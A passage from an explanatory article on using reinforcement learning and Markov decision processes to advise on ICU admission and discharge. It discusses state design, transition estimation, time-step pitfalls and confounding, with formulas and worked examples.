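# Reinforcement learning for ICU admission and patient transfer: building, testing and safeguarding the models

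## The transfer decision and how it is modelled

Reinforcement learning can be used to advise on when a hospital patient should move into an intensive care unit (ICU) and when a patient there can leave. It is the branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where each choice affects the situation for the next and the result may be known only at the end. Hospital transfers fit this description because clinicians review a ward patient several times a day, and each time they either request an ICU bed or leave the patient on the ward until the next review.

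### The ward, the ICU and the way between them

An ICU differs from a general ward mainly in how closely staff watch patients and which failing organs they can support. *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* (Nates, Nunnally and colleagues, 2016), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, assigns one nurse to every one or two ICU patients, who need hourly or invasive monitoring and treatments such as mechanical ventilation. A ward nurse may have up to five patients, who are all supposed to be stable enough to need checks no more often than every four hours. A ward patient can therefore get much worse between checks.

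In *An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU*, Hu, Chan and colleagues studied 174,632 stays at 21 hospitals run by the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente Northern California. In 6.7% of the stays, the patient moved to the ICU from the ward or from transitional care, a level of care between the two. Of the patients who were transferred, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with 2.2% of those who were not. Clinicians send the sickest patients to the ICU, so this gap does not measure the effect of ICU care.

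A transfer from the ward to the ICU can be reactive or proactive. In a reactive transfer, staff move the patient as an emergency after he or she suddenly deteriorates, or "crashes". In a proactive transfer, they move the patient before a crash because the risk of one looks high.

Delaying transfer can harm patients who then crash. *Emergency critical care* cites a study of general hospital patients in which each additional hour of delay before ICU admission was associated with a 3% rise in the adjusted odds of death. At two British hospital sites, Sheik, Abbas and Dixon (2024), in *The challenge of delayed intensive care unit admissions*, found that 26.5% of patients admitted to the ICU after a delay of more than four hours died, against 13.1% of the others, although the two groups had almost the same average severity on admission. However, a prospective cohort study, *Impact of Intensive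 Care Unit Type and Organizational Factors on Mortality*, reports no significant association between waiting time and death, perhaps because its patients waited only briefly. All these figures concern patients who already needed intensive care. They are evidence about the harm of late admission, which is different from the benefit of moving someone who has not yet crashed and might never do so.

Moving a patient to the ICU early may also harm other patients. Peak occupancy in the 21 Kaiser ICUs ranged from 6 to 34 patients, and only 22% of ICU arrivals came from the wards and transitional care. The rest came from the emergency department, the operating rooms and other hospitals, and they compete for the same beds. If a ward patient who would have recovered anyway takes the last bed, then when another patient deteriorates, staff may have to free a bed by sending an ICU patient back to the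 ward early (a demand-driven discharge). Nates and colleagues suggest that hospitals prefer some overtriage (admitting patients who turn out not to need the ICU) to undertriage. They grade this as a weak recommendation on evidence of very low certainty, and they give no figure for how much overtriage is too much.

### Score, alert and policy

Discussions of early transfer often don't distinguish between a risk score, an alert and a transfer policy. A risk score is a prediction. The one Hu and colleagues used estimates the probability that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned ICU transfer within the next 12 hours, and the hospital's computers recalculate it at 4 am, 10 am, 4 pm and 10 pm.

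An alert prompts clinicians, usually when the score passes a set level, and they decide how to respond. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) lists responses that range from closer monitoring or a single dose of fluid to immediate transfer. Some patients who trigger an alert never go to the ICU, because the alert was an error or they have declined rescue treatment. At Kaiser Permanente (2020), trained nurses screen the alerts off-site before the bedside team hears of them.

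A transfer policy specifies, for every state a patient can be in, whether to transfer the patient or wait. The simplest kind is a threshold policy, under which clinicians transfer every patient whose score is at or above a fixed level. Grand-Clément and colleagues assume that the admission decision comes as soon as the score reaches the threshold, and acknowledge that this simplifies what happens on a ward. Crossing a "threshold" in this field can lead to a phone call or to a bed move, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

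Even judged only on accuracy, existing scores would make poor transfer rules. *Carbon dioxide combining power as a predictor of unplanned ICU transfer* cites findings that the National Early Warning Score, which staff compute from vital signs, flags fewer than a third of the patients who later need an unplanned transfer. Meanwhile, 18.4% of ward patients score 5 or more at least once, and the vast majority of these patients are never admitted to the ICU.

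Even a perfectly accurate risk score would not determine when to transfer a patient to the ICU. The score gives the chance that the patient will deteriorate if care continues unchanged, but the decision depends on how much the ICU would lower that chance and on who else could use the bed. Suppose two patients each have a 20% risk of deteriorating by tomorrow. One has failing lungs that a ventilator could support, and the other has a disease that no ICU treatment will slow. Only the first has much to gain from a transfer, although both scores are correct.

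van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical case in which acting on a good prediction does harm. A cancer centre wants to spare patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, the patients with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre thus withholds treatment from the patients whom it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors even better than before.

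A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the observed rates. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, that if a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after clinicians begin to act on it, then acting on it has changed no outcomes and the model was useless for the decision. A hospital that judged a transfer score by its accuracy after launch could therefore keep a harmful rule or drop a helpful one.

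### One patient, reviewed every six hours

A Markov decision process (MDP) combines the prediction, the available actions and the value of the outcomes in one calculation. Grand-Clément and colleagues use an MDP to model a single ward patient whom clinicians review every six hours. They published a later version of their paper as *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies* (2023).

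**States.** At each review the patient has a severity score $i$ between 1 (least sick) and $n$ (sickest). Four further states end the process: a crash ($CR$), recovery and leaving the hospital ($RL$), death on the ward ($D$) and proactive transfer ($PT$). The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action (the Markov assumption). Two patients with a score of 7 therefore have the same prospects in the model, even if one's score has been rising all day and the other's has just fallen from 9.

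**Actions.** Clinicians either wait (action 0) or transfer the patient (action 1).

**Transition probabilities.** A transfer always leads to $PT$. If clinicians wait, the patient moves from score $i$ to score $j$ within six hours with probability $T_{ij}$, or crashes, recovers or dies with probabilities $T_{i,CR}$, $T_{i,RL}$ and $T_{i,D}$. For each $i$, these probabilities add up to 1.

**Rewards.** The reward is $r_W$ for each six-hour period on the ward, and each ending has a final reward, with $r_{RL} \ge r_{PT} \ge r_{CR}$. Recovery on the ward ($r_{RL}$) ranks highest because it uses no ICU bed. The states do not include other patients, so $r_{PT}$ has to account for how occupying a bed affects them.

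The **discount factor** $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward $t$ periods away is multiplied by $\lambda^t$, so with $\lambda = 0.99$, a reward one day (four periods) away keeps about 96% of its value. Many textbooks write $\gamma$ instead of $\lambda$.

**Policy and value.** A policy $\pi$ gives, for each score, the probability $\pi(i)$ of transferring the patient. For the policies of interest here that is always 0 or 1, and under a threshold policy it is 1 from some score $\tau$ upwards. The value of a policy at score $i$ is the total discounted reward that a patient starting there can expect while clinicians follow it:

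$$V^{\pi}(i) = E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \lambda^t r_{i_t} \,\Big|\, i_0 = i\Big]$$

where $i_t$ is the patient's state after $t$ periods, and each ending pays its reward once.

The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of a state under the best policy is the larger of what transferring now is worth and what waiting one period and then acting as well as possible is worth. In symbols:

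$$V(i) = \max\Big\{\, r_W + \lambda r_{PT},\;\; r_W + \lambda\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{ij}V(j) + T_{i,CR}\,r_{CR} + T_{i,RL}\,r_{RL} + T_{i,D}\,r_D\Big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the value of transfer, which in this model is the same at every score. The second is the value of waiting. It includes $V(j)$, the best value at the patient's score six hours later, so unlike a rule that compares only this period's risks, it accounts for the chance to transfer at the next review.

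Some invented numbers show the equation at work. Take two scores, 1 (stable) and 2 (severe), with $\lambda = 0.99$ and no reward for time on the ward. Recovery earns 100, a proactive transfer 80, a crash 50 and death 0. If clinicians wait, the probabilities for the next six hours are these:

| Score now | Score 1 | Score 2 | Crash | Recovery | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 |
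| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Transfer is worth 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 from either score. Waiting is worth about 87.9 at score 1 and 71.0 at score 2, so the best policy is to wait at 1 and transfer at 2. If the ICU is crowded and the hospital lowers the reward for a transfer to 55, transfer is worth about 54 and waiting at score 2 about 60. The best action for the sicker patient then changes from transferring to waiting, even though that patient's chance of crashing in the next six hours is still one in five.

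### Planning, offline learning and learning by trial

Computing a policy when every probability and reward is known, as in the example, is called planning. Most research on ICU transfer uses planning. Researchers estimate the transition probabilities from hospital records, choose the rewards and then solve the MDP. One method, value iteration, starts with a guess at $V$, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess and repeats until the values converge. The Kaiser model uses planning, as does *Managing Admission and Discharge Processes in Intensive Care Units* (Bai et al., 2021), which treats admission and discharge in a single MDP for times when beds run short.

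Offline reinforcement learning, in its most common form, skips the table of transition probabilities. The algorithm estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ directly from recorded steps. Each step consists of the state a patient was in, what clinicians did, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $s'$. For every step the algorithm nudges $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \lambda \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

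which is the Bellman equation again, with one recorded outcome in place of the average over possible outcomes. Since nobody has to fill in a table, the state can hold dozens of vital signs and laboratory values. The technique is common inside the ICU, above all for drugs: of the 21 papers that Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, reviewed, 16 dealt with dosing and three with the timing of an intervention, such as taking a patient off a ventilator. The datasets have grown since. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) draws on 47,144 ICU stays, where earlier studies of the same problem had at most 6,843.

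Both approaches depend on what clinicians did. The $\max$ in the formula ranges over every action, including those that clinicians almost never took in that state, for which there is little data to estimate $Q$. Planning has a similar problem, because the probabilities for waiting come only from patients whom clinicians chose to leave on the ward. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that some offline algorithms are conservative about actions the data do not support, but that this cannot recover a treatment effect that the records do not reveal.

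Reinforcement learning in its original form works by trial and error. A program learning the board game Go can lose any number of games while it finds out which moves work, but the equivalent on a ward would be leaving a deteriorating patient without an ICU bed to see what happens. Most reinforcement learning in health care is therefore offline, as Zhao observes, meaning that it learns from existing data. Hu and colleagues regard even a randomised trial of ICU admission as infeasible, so they used past records.

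### Discharge from the ICU

Discharge from the ICU is the reverse decision, and the problem is when to stop intensive care. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) divide each ICU stay into 12-hour windows and ask in each window whether intensive care should continue. They use 12 hours because clinicians reassess readiness for discharge about twice a day. A longer stay may help the patient survive, but it is expensive and may keep another patient from getting a bed. Discharge practice varies, and they cite a survey covering 40 countries in which only about half of the ICUs had a discharge protocol.

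Proactive transfer is also formally a stopping problem, since the process in the single-patient model ends when clinicians choose to transfer. Discharge differs in two ways. Much of the monitoring ends when the patient leaves, so records become sparse just as the consequences of the decision begin. Simha and colleagues also report 90-day mortality and ICU days separately, rather than combining survival and length of stay into a single reward, and count a strategy as an improvement on current care only if both fall.

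Admission and discharge models can both go wrong in the states that describe the patient, the transition probabilities between those states, the rewards, and the evaluation that estimates how the finished policy would perform.

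## Choosing patient states, time steps and transition probabilities

Modellers choose the states first, because every probability and reward in an MDP is defined for a state. The Kaiser Permanente model has so few states that the effect of each choice is easy to follow.

### From hospital records to ten severity scores

Grand-Clément and colleagues began with 296,381 hospitalisations at 21 Kaiser hospitals. Each record included the patient's age, sex, admitting diagnosis, severity of illness on arrival, and the timing of their stay in each unit. The researchers removed 11,463 records with missing or impossible entries, such as a departure recorded before arrival, and 5,781 that involved a hospital transfer. The largest cut came from keeping only medical patients admitted through the emergency department, which left the 174,632 stays mentioned in the previous section. Patients recovering from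 planned surgery follow a different course, so leaving them out makes the rest more alike, but the model cannot be used for them.

The state is the patient's Advance Alert Monitor (AAM) risk score, which predicts the probability of ICU transfer or death on the ward within the next 12 hours. A probability above 8% triggers an alert. The score's inputs include vital signs, laboratory tests, the patient's location in the hospital and separate scores for acute illness and long-term conditions.

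For their model, Grand-Clément and colleagues divided the scores into ten groups of unequal size. The five lowest groups each hold roughly 15% to 20% of patients, and the five highest hold about 2% each. They made the top groups small to follow the sickest patients more accurately, because ten equal groups would have put the sickest 10% of patients in a single state.

A threshold policy cannot split a group of patients, so the group sizes limit which policies the model can represent. Clinicians transfer 10.2% of patients with the threshold at 6 and 27.1% with the threshold at 5. The model has no threshold in between, although a hospital with a few spare beds might well want one.

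Even the small groups may mix patients with different prospects. In the paper, mortality rises gradually from 0.01% in group 1 to 0.70% in group 9, then jumps nearly tenfold to 6.84% in group 10. This suggests that group 10 includes everyone from patients slightly sicker than those in group 9 to patients close to death.

The score also depends on past clinical practice, because one of the two outcomes it predicts is ICU transfer, which clinicians decide. A high score therefore reflects both how ill the patient is and how readily clinicians used to transfer similar patients. If a hospital adopts a new transfer policy, the same score may correspond to a different degree of illness.

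### Counting the transitions

The model moves in steps of six hours because Kaiser updates the score that often. For everything that can happen while a patient waits, Grand-Clément and colleagues used observed frequencies:

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of six-hour steps that began at score $i$, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of those that ended in $j$, which can be any of the ten scores, a crash, a recovery or a death. As an invented example, if 40,000 steps began at score 9 and 1,200 of them ended in a crash, the estimated crash probability at score 9 would be 3%. Ten scores with 13 possible results each make 130 probabilities.

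The 130 transition probabilities are few for so much data. Patients who never entered the ICU stayed 81 hours on average, or between 13 and 14 steps, so the records contain roughly two million steps. Most of the probabilities are estimated from thousands of observations and have narrow confidence intervals. Those for rare events are estimated from far fewer observations. For example, a sudden worsening from score 3 to score 9 occurs in about 7 of every 10,000 steps that begin at score 3.

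Collecting more data does not fix mislabelled exits from the ward. If modellers count every recorded move from the ward to the ICU as a crash, the estimated crash probability will be too high, because some of those patients had not crashed and a worried doctor moved them as a precaution. If modellers instead drop the stays that ended in a precautionary move, the data on waiting will be missing the patients doctors were most worried about, and waiting will look safer than it was. Modellers should state which rule they used and try the other one too.

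### What a match in ward mortality can show

Grand-Clément and colleagues checked the probabilities by using them to simulate the whole hospital and comparing the simulated outcomes with the records. Ward mortality was 1.93% in the simulation and 2.2% in the data, which they call comparable. The simulation produces 27 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients than the recorded rate implies, a shortfall of about one in eight.

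A check like this can catch gross mistakes. If someone had swapped two exits in the table, or treated six-hour probabilities as daily ones, the simulated mortality would probably have been far off. But it barely tests the Markov assumption, because a model built from counts reproduces the total number of deaths in its own data whether or not the assumption is true.

The proof is a matter of bookkeeping. Let $A_j$ be the number of patients who start their stay at score $j$. Every step that begins at $j$ is either a patient's first step or follows a step that ended at $j$, so

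$$N_j = A_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_{ij} = A_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i \hat T_{ij}$$

The expected number of visits to each score in the fitted model satisfies the same equations. Because every patient eventually leaves the ward, these equations have only one solution, so simulated patients visit each score exactly as often, on average, as the real patients did. The expected number of deaths in the model is therefore $\sum_i N_i \hat T_{i,D}$, which equals the number of deaths in the records. This result holds only if the records cover complete stays, the mix of starting scores is the same and the transfer policy doesn't change. Kaiser's hospital simulation also includes ICU stays, readmissions and arrivals that vary over time, which could produce a gap like the one between 1.93% and 2.2%.

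A model can predict the correct number of crashes and still miss patients who should be transferred. Suppose 1,000 patients are at score 8. Half have just climbed from 7, and 6% of them will crash in the next six hours. The other half have just come down from 9, and 2% of them will crash. The model uses the average crash probability of 4% for everyone at score 8, so it correctly predicts 40 crashes. If a transfer is worthwhile when the risk of a crash exceeds 5%, the model leaves all 1,000 patients on the ward, including the 500 who were getting worse and will account for 30 of the crashes.

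A new policy can make the error larger. If the hospital starts to transfer everyone who reaches score 9, no patient on the ward can come down from 9 to 8. Everyone at score 8 then has a rising score, and their true crash probability is 6%, but the model still uses 4%. Comparing the model with the old records could not have revealed this, because those records include patients who rose to 8 and patients who came down to it.

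### What the states leave out

The score does not fully capture a patient's history, such as whether the patient has been improving or getting worse. The ten states also leave out the diagnosis, although Kaiser's records include it, so a patient with pneumonia and a patient with a bleeding ulcer can have the same score and therefore get the same recommendation. Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of any transfer policy will depend heavily on how well the score describes the patient.

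Limits on treatment are harder to see in the data. Grand-Clément and colleagues leave directives against rescue treatment out of their model to focus on uncertain parameters, and their listed exclusions do not remove patients with such directives from the data. When one of these patients dies on the ward, the death raises $\hat T_{i,D}$ for everyone at that score. Waiting then looks more dangerous than it is for patients who would accept intensive care, because staff would try to rescue them. The model would also recommend transfer for patients who have declined it. Modellers can avoid both errors by recording the directive in the state or by excluding these patients before counting transitions.

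The model stops following the score once a patient has been in the ICU. When a patient crashes, the hospital simulation draws the remaining hospital stay at random, with a mean of 12.54 days and a standard deviation of 10.13 days. The patient spends part of that time in the ICU and the rest on the ward, and has a 16.88% chance of needing the ICU again. At the end, the patient dies or recovers with a fixed probability, which is the same whether the patient crashed from score 2 or score 10.

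Grand-Clément and colleagues give two reasons for using averages here. Patients who have been in the ICU are sicker than other ward patients and would need their own transition table, but there are too few of them to estimate one with any precision. Averages also let the simulation show directly how an ICU discharge affects length of stay and mortality. However, the model cannot identify which patients recover well after a transfer, which would help in deciding whom to transfer.

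Adding more to the state leaves less data for estimating each probability. Adding only the previous score turns 10 states into 100 and 130 probabilities into 1,300. The dataset has two million steps, but they are spread very unevenly. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, only about 300 steps follow a jump in score from 3 to 9. If 5% of those ended in a crash, the estimate would be based on 15 patients, and adding five diagnosis groups would divide them again. Modellers therefore have to pick the few parts of the history that matter most for the decision.

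### Two patients in the same state

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, tested how much the missing history matters in real patients who were already in the ICU. Their "patient world model" is a neural network that takes a patient's record so far and predicts how it will continue. It covers 64 measured variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 25 types of event. The network can generate a whole simulated stay by sampling a prediction, adding it to the record and predicting again. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one hospital in Boston.

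Li and colleagues compared it with two models that have only five states: no organ support, support for one organ system (breathing or circulation), support for both, discharge alive, and death. In the first, a Markov model, the chance of moving to another state depends on the present state and on how long ago the patient entered the ICU. In the second, a semi-Markov model, it also depends on how long the patient has been in the present state. They estimated both models from observed hourly transitions, much as Grand-Clément and colleagues did with six-hourly ones.

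The compact Markov and semi-Markov models predicted the share of patients in each state at least as well as the network did. Li and colleagues compared predicted and actual shares hour by hour over 14 days, using 256 ICU stays not used to develop any of the models. The average error was 1.58% for the network, 1.53% for the Markov model and 1.24% for the semi-Markov model. Part of the explanation is that a model that counts moves from one hour to the next will roughly reproduce the number of patients in each state, even if patients within a state differ greatly.

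Li and colleagues then compared patients in the same state. They formed 404 pairs of patients who had just begun a period of support for one organ system. Both patients in a pair received the same kind of support and had been in the ICU for the same number of hours. The compact models treat the two patients as identical, although one had moved up from no support and the other down from support for both systems.

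The share of patients who came off support altogether within 24 hours was 6.68 percentage points lower among those who had moved up than among those who had come down. The network predicted a difference of 6.40 points, and both compact models predicted no difference.

The result is less precise than those figures suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the observed difference runs from 0.25 to 12.87 points, so the close agreement with the network may be partly luck. The compact models could not have represented the difference, because their states did not record where a patient had come from. One extra item in the state would have made this possible. Li and colleagues accept this, but point out that a modeller must suspect that an item matters before adding it, whereas the network takes the whole record as input.

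The network's own totals also hid errors. In a larger test with 670 patients, it predicted an average ICU stay of 2.92 days over the first 14 days, close to the actual 2.80, but it predicted that 44.2% of patients would start breathing support during that time, when only 29.7% did. A hospital that used these predictions to plan capacity would have had about the right number of ICU beds but bought too many ventilators.

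Developers of a transfer model should check its predictions within each state as well as overall. They can compare predicted and observed crash rates separately for patients whose score has risen and those whose score has fallen, for the main diagnoses and for each hospital. If the rates differ enough to change the recommendation, the state needs another variable. Better predictions still do not show what a transfer would achieve. Li and colleagues say that their network, like the compact models, learns associations under the care that patients historically received, not causal effects.

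### How long a step should be

The length of a step determines how long clinicians must wait before they can change a decision. Suppose the invented two-score patient from the previous section is at the stable score 1. With six-hour steps and a policy of transferring at score 2, the chance of a crash within 12 hours is 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 1.8%. With a single 12-hour step, a patient who moves to score 2 after six hours is not reviewed then and stays on the ward, with a 20% risk of crashing. This adds 0.05 × 0.20 and brings the total to 2.8%. The patient's illness is the same in both models, but waiting is more dangerous in the second. A model with long steps may therefore recommend transfer earlier than necessary for a hospital that reviews patients often.

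Long time steps also hide changes in a patient's condition between scores. Kaiser's scores arrive on a fixed schedule, but patients can crash at any time. If a patient scores 3 at 10 am, gets worse at noon and crashes at 3 pm, before the next score, the data show a crash from score 3. They omit the worsening at noon, which a nurse may well have noticed.

The problem is worse when researchers must first fit irregular measurements and decisions into regular intervals, which is called temporal resampling or binning. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), Frost, Vaidya and Harris reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care and found that 43 used resampled data. They then examined how resampling affects the records of 12,238 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV who received insulin through a drip.

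Resampling can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is normal from 9:00 to 10:00, but a nurse measures high glucose at 10:20 and raises the insulin rate at 10:34. With one-hour intervals, the high measurement and the insulin increase fall in the same interval. Researchers usually pair each action with the measurements from the previous interval, so that the algorithm does not see the action's results in advance. In the resampled data, the insulin increase is therefore paired with normal glucose and followed by high glucose, and an algorithm could conclude that insulin raises blood glucose.

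Frost and colleagues found that more than 70% of such pairs appeared in the wrong order, and that wider intervals made the problem worse. This would be expected given how quickly staff respond. The median delay between high glucose and a higher insulin rate was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same hour about three times in four. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate treatment decisions into one.

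To find out whether this harms the resulting policy, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal studies. They modified it so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A competent but imperfect program took the clinician's place and generated the training records. Frost and colleagues made four versions of these records: one with the original timing, one that treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, one that averaged the data over 2 hours, and one that averaged it over 4 hours. They trained three algorithms on each version. One imitates the recorded decisions, and the other two are designed to improve on them while staying close to what the records support. They ran each combination 50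 times and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

The two algorithms that try to improve on the records did best with the original timing, and clearly beat the simulated clinician. Performance fell as the intervals grew. With 4-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original timing.

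Researchers usually check a policy's safety by estimating its value from past records before anyone tries it on patients, but this check did not reveal the failure. When Frost and colleagues used the averaged data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than what the policies achieved in the simulator, because the same errors had distorted both the training data and the test data. With the original timing, the estimates were reasonably accurate.

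Cutting the records into very short steps did not solve the problem either. An algorithm that learns from 10-minute steps is trained to choose doses that can be changed 10 minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, a dose meant to be brief continues far too long. The shorter steps also did worse than expected when the simulator allowed a decision every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small mistakes add up, because a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions.

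They recommend keeping the real time between decisions. In the notation of the previous section, the target for $Q(s,a)$ becomes

$$r + \lambda^{\Delta t} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the total discounted reward collected in the meantime. With equal steps of length 1, this is the ordinary formula again. Only one of the 50 studies they reviewed explicitly modelled irregular timing.

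The same problem can arise with ICU transfers, because the mechanism does not depend on insulin. If a nurse notices falling oxygen levels at 2 pm and the patient leaves for the ICU at 2:30, data in four-hour intervals can show the transfer before the reason for it. Researchers can check for this by counting how often a warning sign and the response to it fall into the same interval. The size of the effect will not carry over directly, because giving insulin is quite different from requesting an ICU bed. The time to the next decision was also random in the simulator, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The trial did not cover planning models such as Kaiser's.

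### States learned from data

A hospital without a score like Kaiser's can use an algorithm to find the states. Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Houston company Dascena, did this for ICU discharge in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care via a data-driven policy learning* (2021), using MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database.

They divided each ICU stay into 12-hour periods and combined the measurements in each period, averaging most vital signs and laboratory values and adding up quantities such as urine output. Where a value was missing, they carried the last one forward. They then applied k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centre points in the data and assigns each period to the nearest centre. The algorithm moves the centres to make the sum of squared distances as small as possible:

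$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{y \in Y_i} \lVert y - c_i \rVert^2$$

Here $y$ is the list of measurements for one 12-hour period, $Y_i$ is the set of periods in cluster $i$, and $c_i$ is its centre. Lejarza and colleagues chose 400 clusters, and each cluster became a state. Too few states would describe patients poorly, while too many would leave too little data to estimate the transitions. Results were similar with 350 and 450 clusters.

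These states use far more information than a single score does. The clustering algorithm did not use data on deaths, yet average mortality varied smoothly across the clusters, which suggests that the clusters reflect real differences in severity. Readmission within 30 days was most common after moderately severe states, perhaps because those patients left before they had fully recovered.

Clinicians can understand and question a score-based rule such as "transfer at 6 or above" because scores are ordered, but the 400 learned clusters have no order, so their policy is a list of 400 separate recommendations. Distance between patients in the data also may not match clinical importance. Lejarza and colleagues rescaled the measurements to a common range before clustering, so a harmless change in one measurement can count as much as a dangerous change in another. Averaging over 12 hours can also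 hide an hour-long collapse in blood pressure.

Lejarza and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting, as at Kaiser, but their 400 states allow 160,000 possible transitions. Clinicians rarely discharge the sickest patients, so a very severe state could have few readmissions and wrongly appear safe for discharge. To prevent this, the researchers counted each death in hospital as an unsuccessful discharge from the patient's last state. This protects the sickest patients, but the resulting failure rate is no longer the one observed among real discharges.

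Lejarza and colleagues checked their estimates on held-back patients, comparing expected and actual numbers of transitions, and found close agreement across 50 random splits of the data. This is a stronger test than Kaiser's mortality comparison because it uses new patients and covers individual transitions, but it tests only one step at a time and does not account for how each patient reached the state. Their second check was much weaker. They simulated how long patients stay in each state and found that the times roughly followed an exponential curve. But in any Markov model with fixed probabilities, the time spent in a state follows the discrete counterpart of that curve, so the simulation would have given this result even if real patients behaved quite differently.

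In the most important test, Lejarza and colleagues applied their policy to the stays of patients who later died in hospital. The policy sometimes recommended discharge during a brief improvement, after which the patient deteriorated rapidly and died. At the time of the recommendation, these patients' states had almost the same mortality risk as those of patients who survived. Their earlier states had been worse, but the model could not take that into account. It is the same weakness that Li and colleagues measured, in a model with 400 states instead of five.

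Lejarza and colleagues suggest adding earlier measurements to the data before clustering, or letting the transitions depend on previous states. As a simpler safeguard in practice, they propose that clinicians review the patient's history and keep the patient in the ICU for brief observation when the model recommends discharge.

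## Estimating how much an early ICU transfer helps

The transition probabilities describe what happens to patients who stay on the ward. A transfer policy also depends on how the same patients would have fared in the ICU. The benefit of moving a patient now can be written as

$$B(x) = p_{\text{wait}}(x) - p_{\text{transfer}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is what clinicians know about the patient at a review, $p_{\text{wait}}$ is the risk of dying in hospital if clinicians keep such patients on the ward for now, and $p_{\text{transfer}}$ is the risk if they transfer them immediately. Patients who wait can still be transferred later, so those who deteriorate suddenly but are saved in the ICU count as survivors in $p_{\text{wait}}$. Comparing the two risks is difficult because each patient either stays or moves, so the records never contain both outcomes for the same person.

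### Two death probabilities in the Kaiser model

In the 2020 version of their paper, Grand-Clément and colleagues put the probability of death at 0.09% after a proactive transfer and 47.61% after a crash. The difference of 47.5 percentage points does not measure how much an early transfer lowers a patient's risk of death, because the crash figure covers only patients who crashed, and most of the patients whom clinicians might move early would never have crashed.

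If 10 of 100 patients with the same score would crash on the ward, and 47.61% of patients who crash die, keeping all 100 there would lead to an average of 4.76 deaths among those who crash. If clinicians transfer all 100 early and 0.09% die, the average is 0.09 deaths. Ignoring any other deaths on the ward, early transfer therefore prevents about 4.7 deaths per 100 patients. This lowers each patient's estimated risk of death by 4.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the apparent gap between 47.61% and 0.09%.

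The MDP makes this correction automatically, because it multiplies the value of a crash by the chance of one. But it does not correct the assumption that early transfer would save 98% of the patients who would otherwise crash and die, which is needed for deaths to fall from 4.76 to 0.09. That assumption is more doubtful, because some of these patients have illnesses that would kill them in the ICU too. If early transfer prevented only a third of the deaths, the benefit would be 1.6 points.

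The origin of the 0.09% is unclear. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe the crash figure as a sample mean and say they estimated the 0.09% "similarly". But a simple count of deaths is unlikely to give such a low rate, since 2.2% of the patients who never went to the ICU died, about 24 times the rate. Their appendix mentions that some parameters may come from regression models. One of those models, which Hu and colleagues fitted to the same hospitals' data, predicts a mortality of 0.1% after transfer, so the 0.09% may be a similar prediction.

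The appendix also lists a mortality rate after proactive transfer for each score. These rates, mentioned earlier, reach 6.84% at score 10. Weighted by the number of patients at each score, they average 0.21%. Among patients scoring 6 or above, whom a hospital with a threshold of 6 would transfer, they average 1.65%. The single-patient model nevertheless uses 0.09% for everyone.

The paper also uses 6.84% as the chance that a very sick patient dies during each six hours spent waiting for an ICU bed. At that rate, about a quarter of these patients would die within a day. The risk per six hours on the ward is very unlikely to equal the risk over a whole hospital stay after an early transfer, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

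Some of these errors matter more than others. With the paper's reward values, replacing 0.09% with 1.65% lowers the value of a transfer by only 1.5%, because nearly all transferred patients survive either way. Lowering the crash figure from 47.61% to 30% would raise the value of a crash by about a quarter, which makes waiting more attractive.

### Why ICU and ward patients are hard to compare

Confounding makes it misleading to estimate the benefit by comparing patients who went to the ICU with patients who stayed on the ward. The things that lead clinicians to transfer a patient also affect whether the patient survives.

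An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same severity score. Of these, 200 look pale and confused, which the score does not record. Their risk of death is 20% on the ward and 10% in the ICU. For the other 800, it is 2% and 1%, so intensive care halves the risk for every patient. Doctors notice who looks ill and transfer 150 of the 200, but only 100 of the 800.

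In the ICU, 16 of the 250 patients (6.4%) die, compared with 24 of the 750 (3.2%) on the ward. A researcher who compared patients with equal scores would conclude that the ICU doubles the risk of death.

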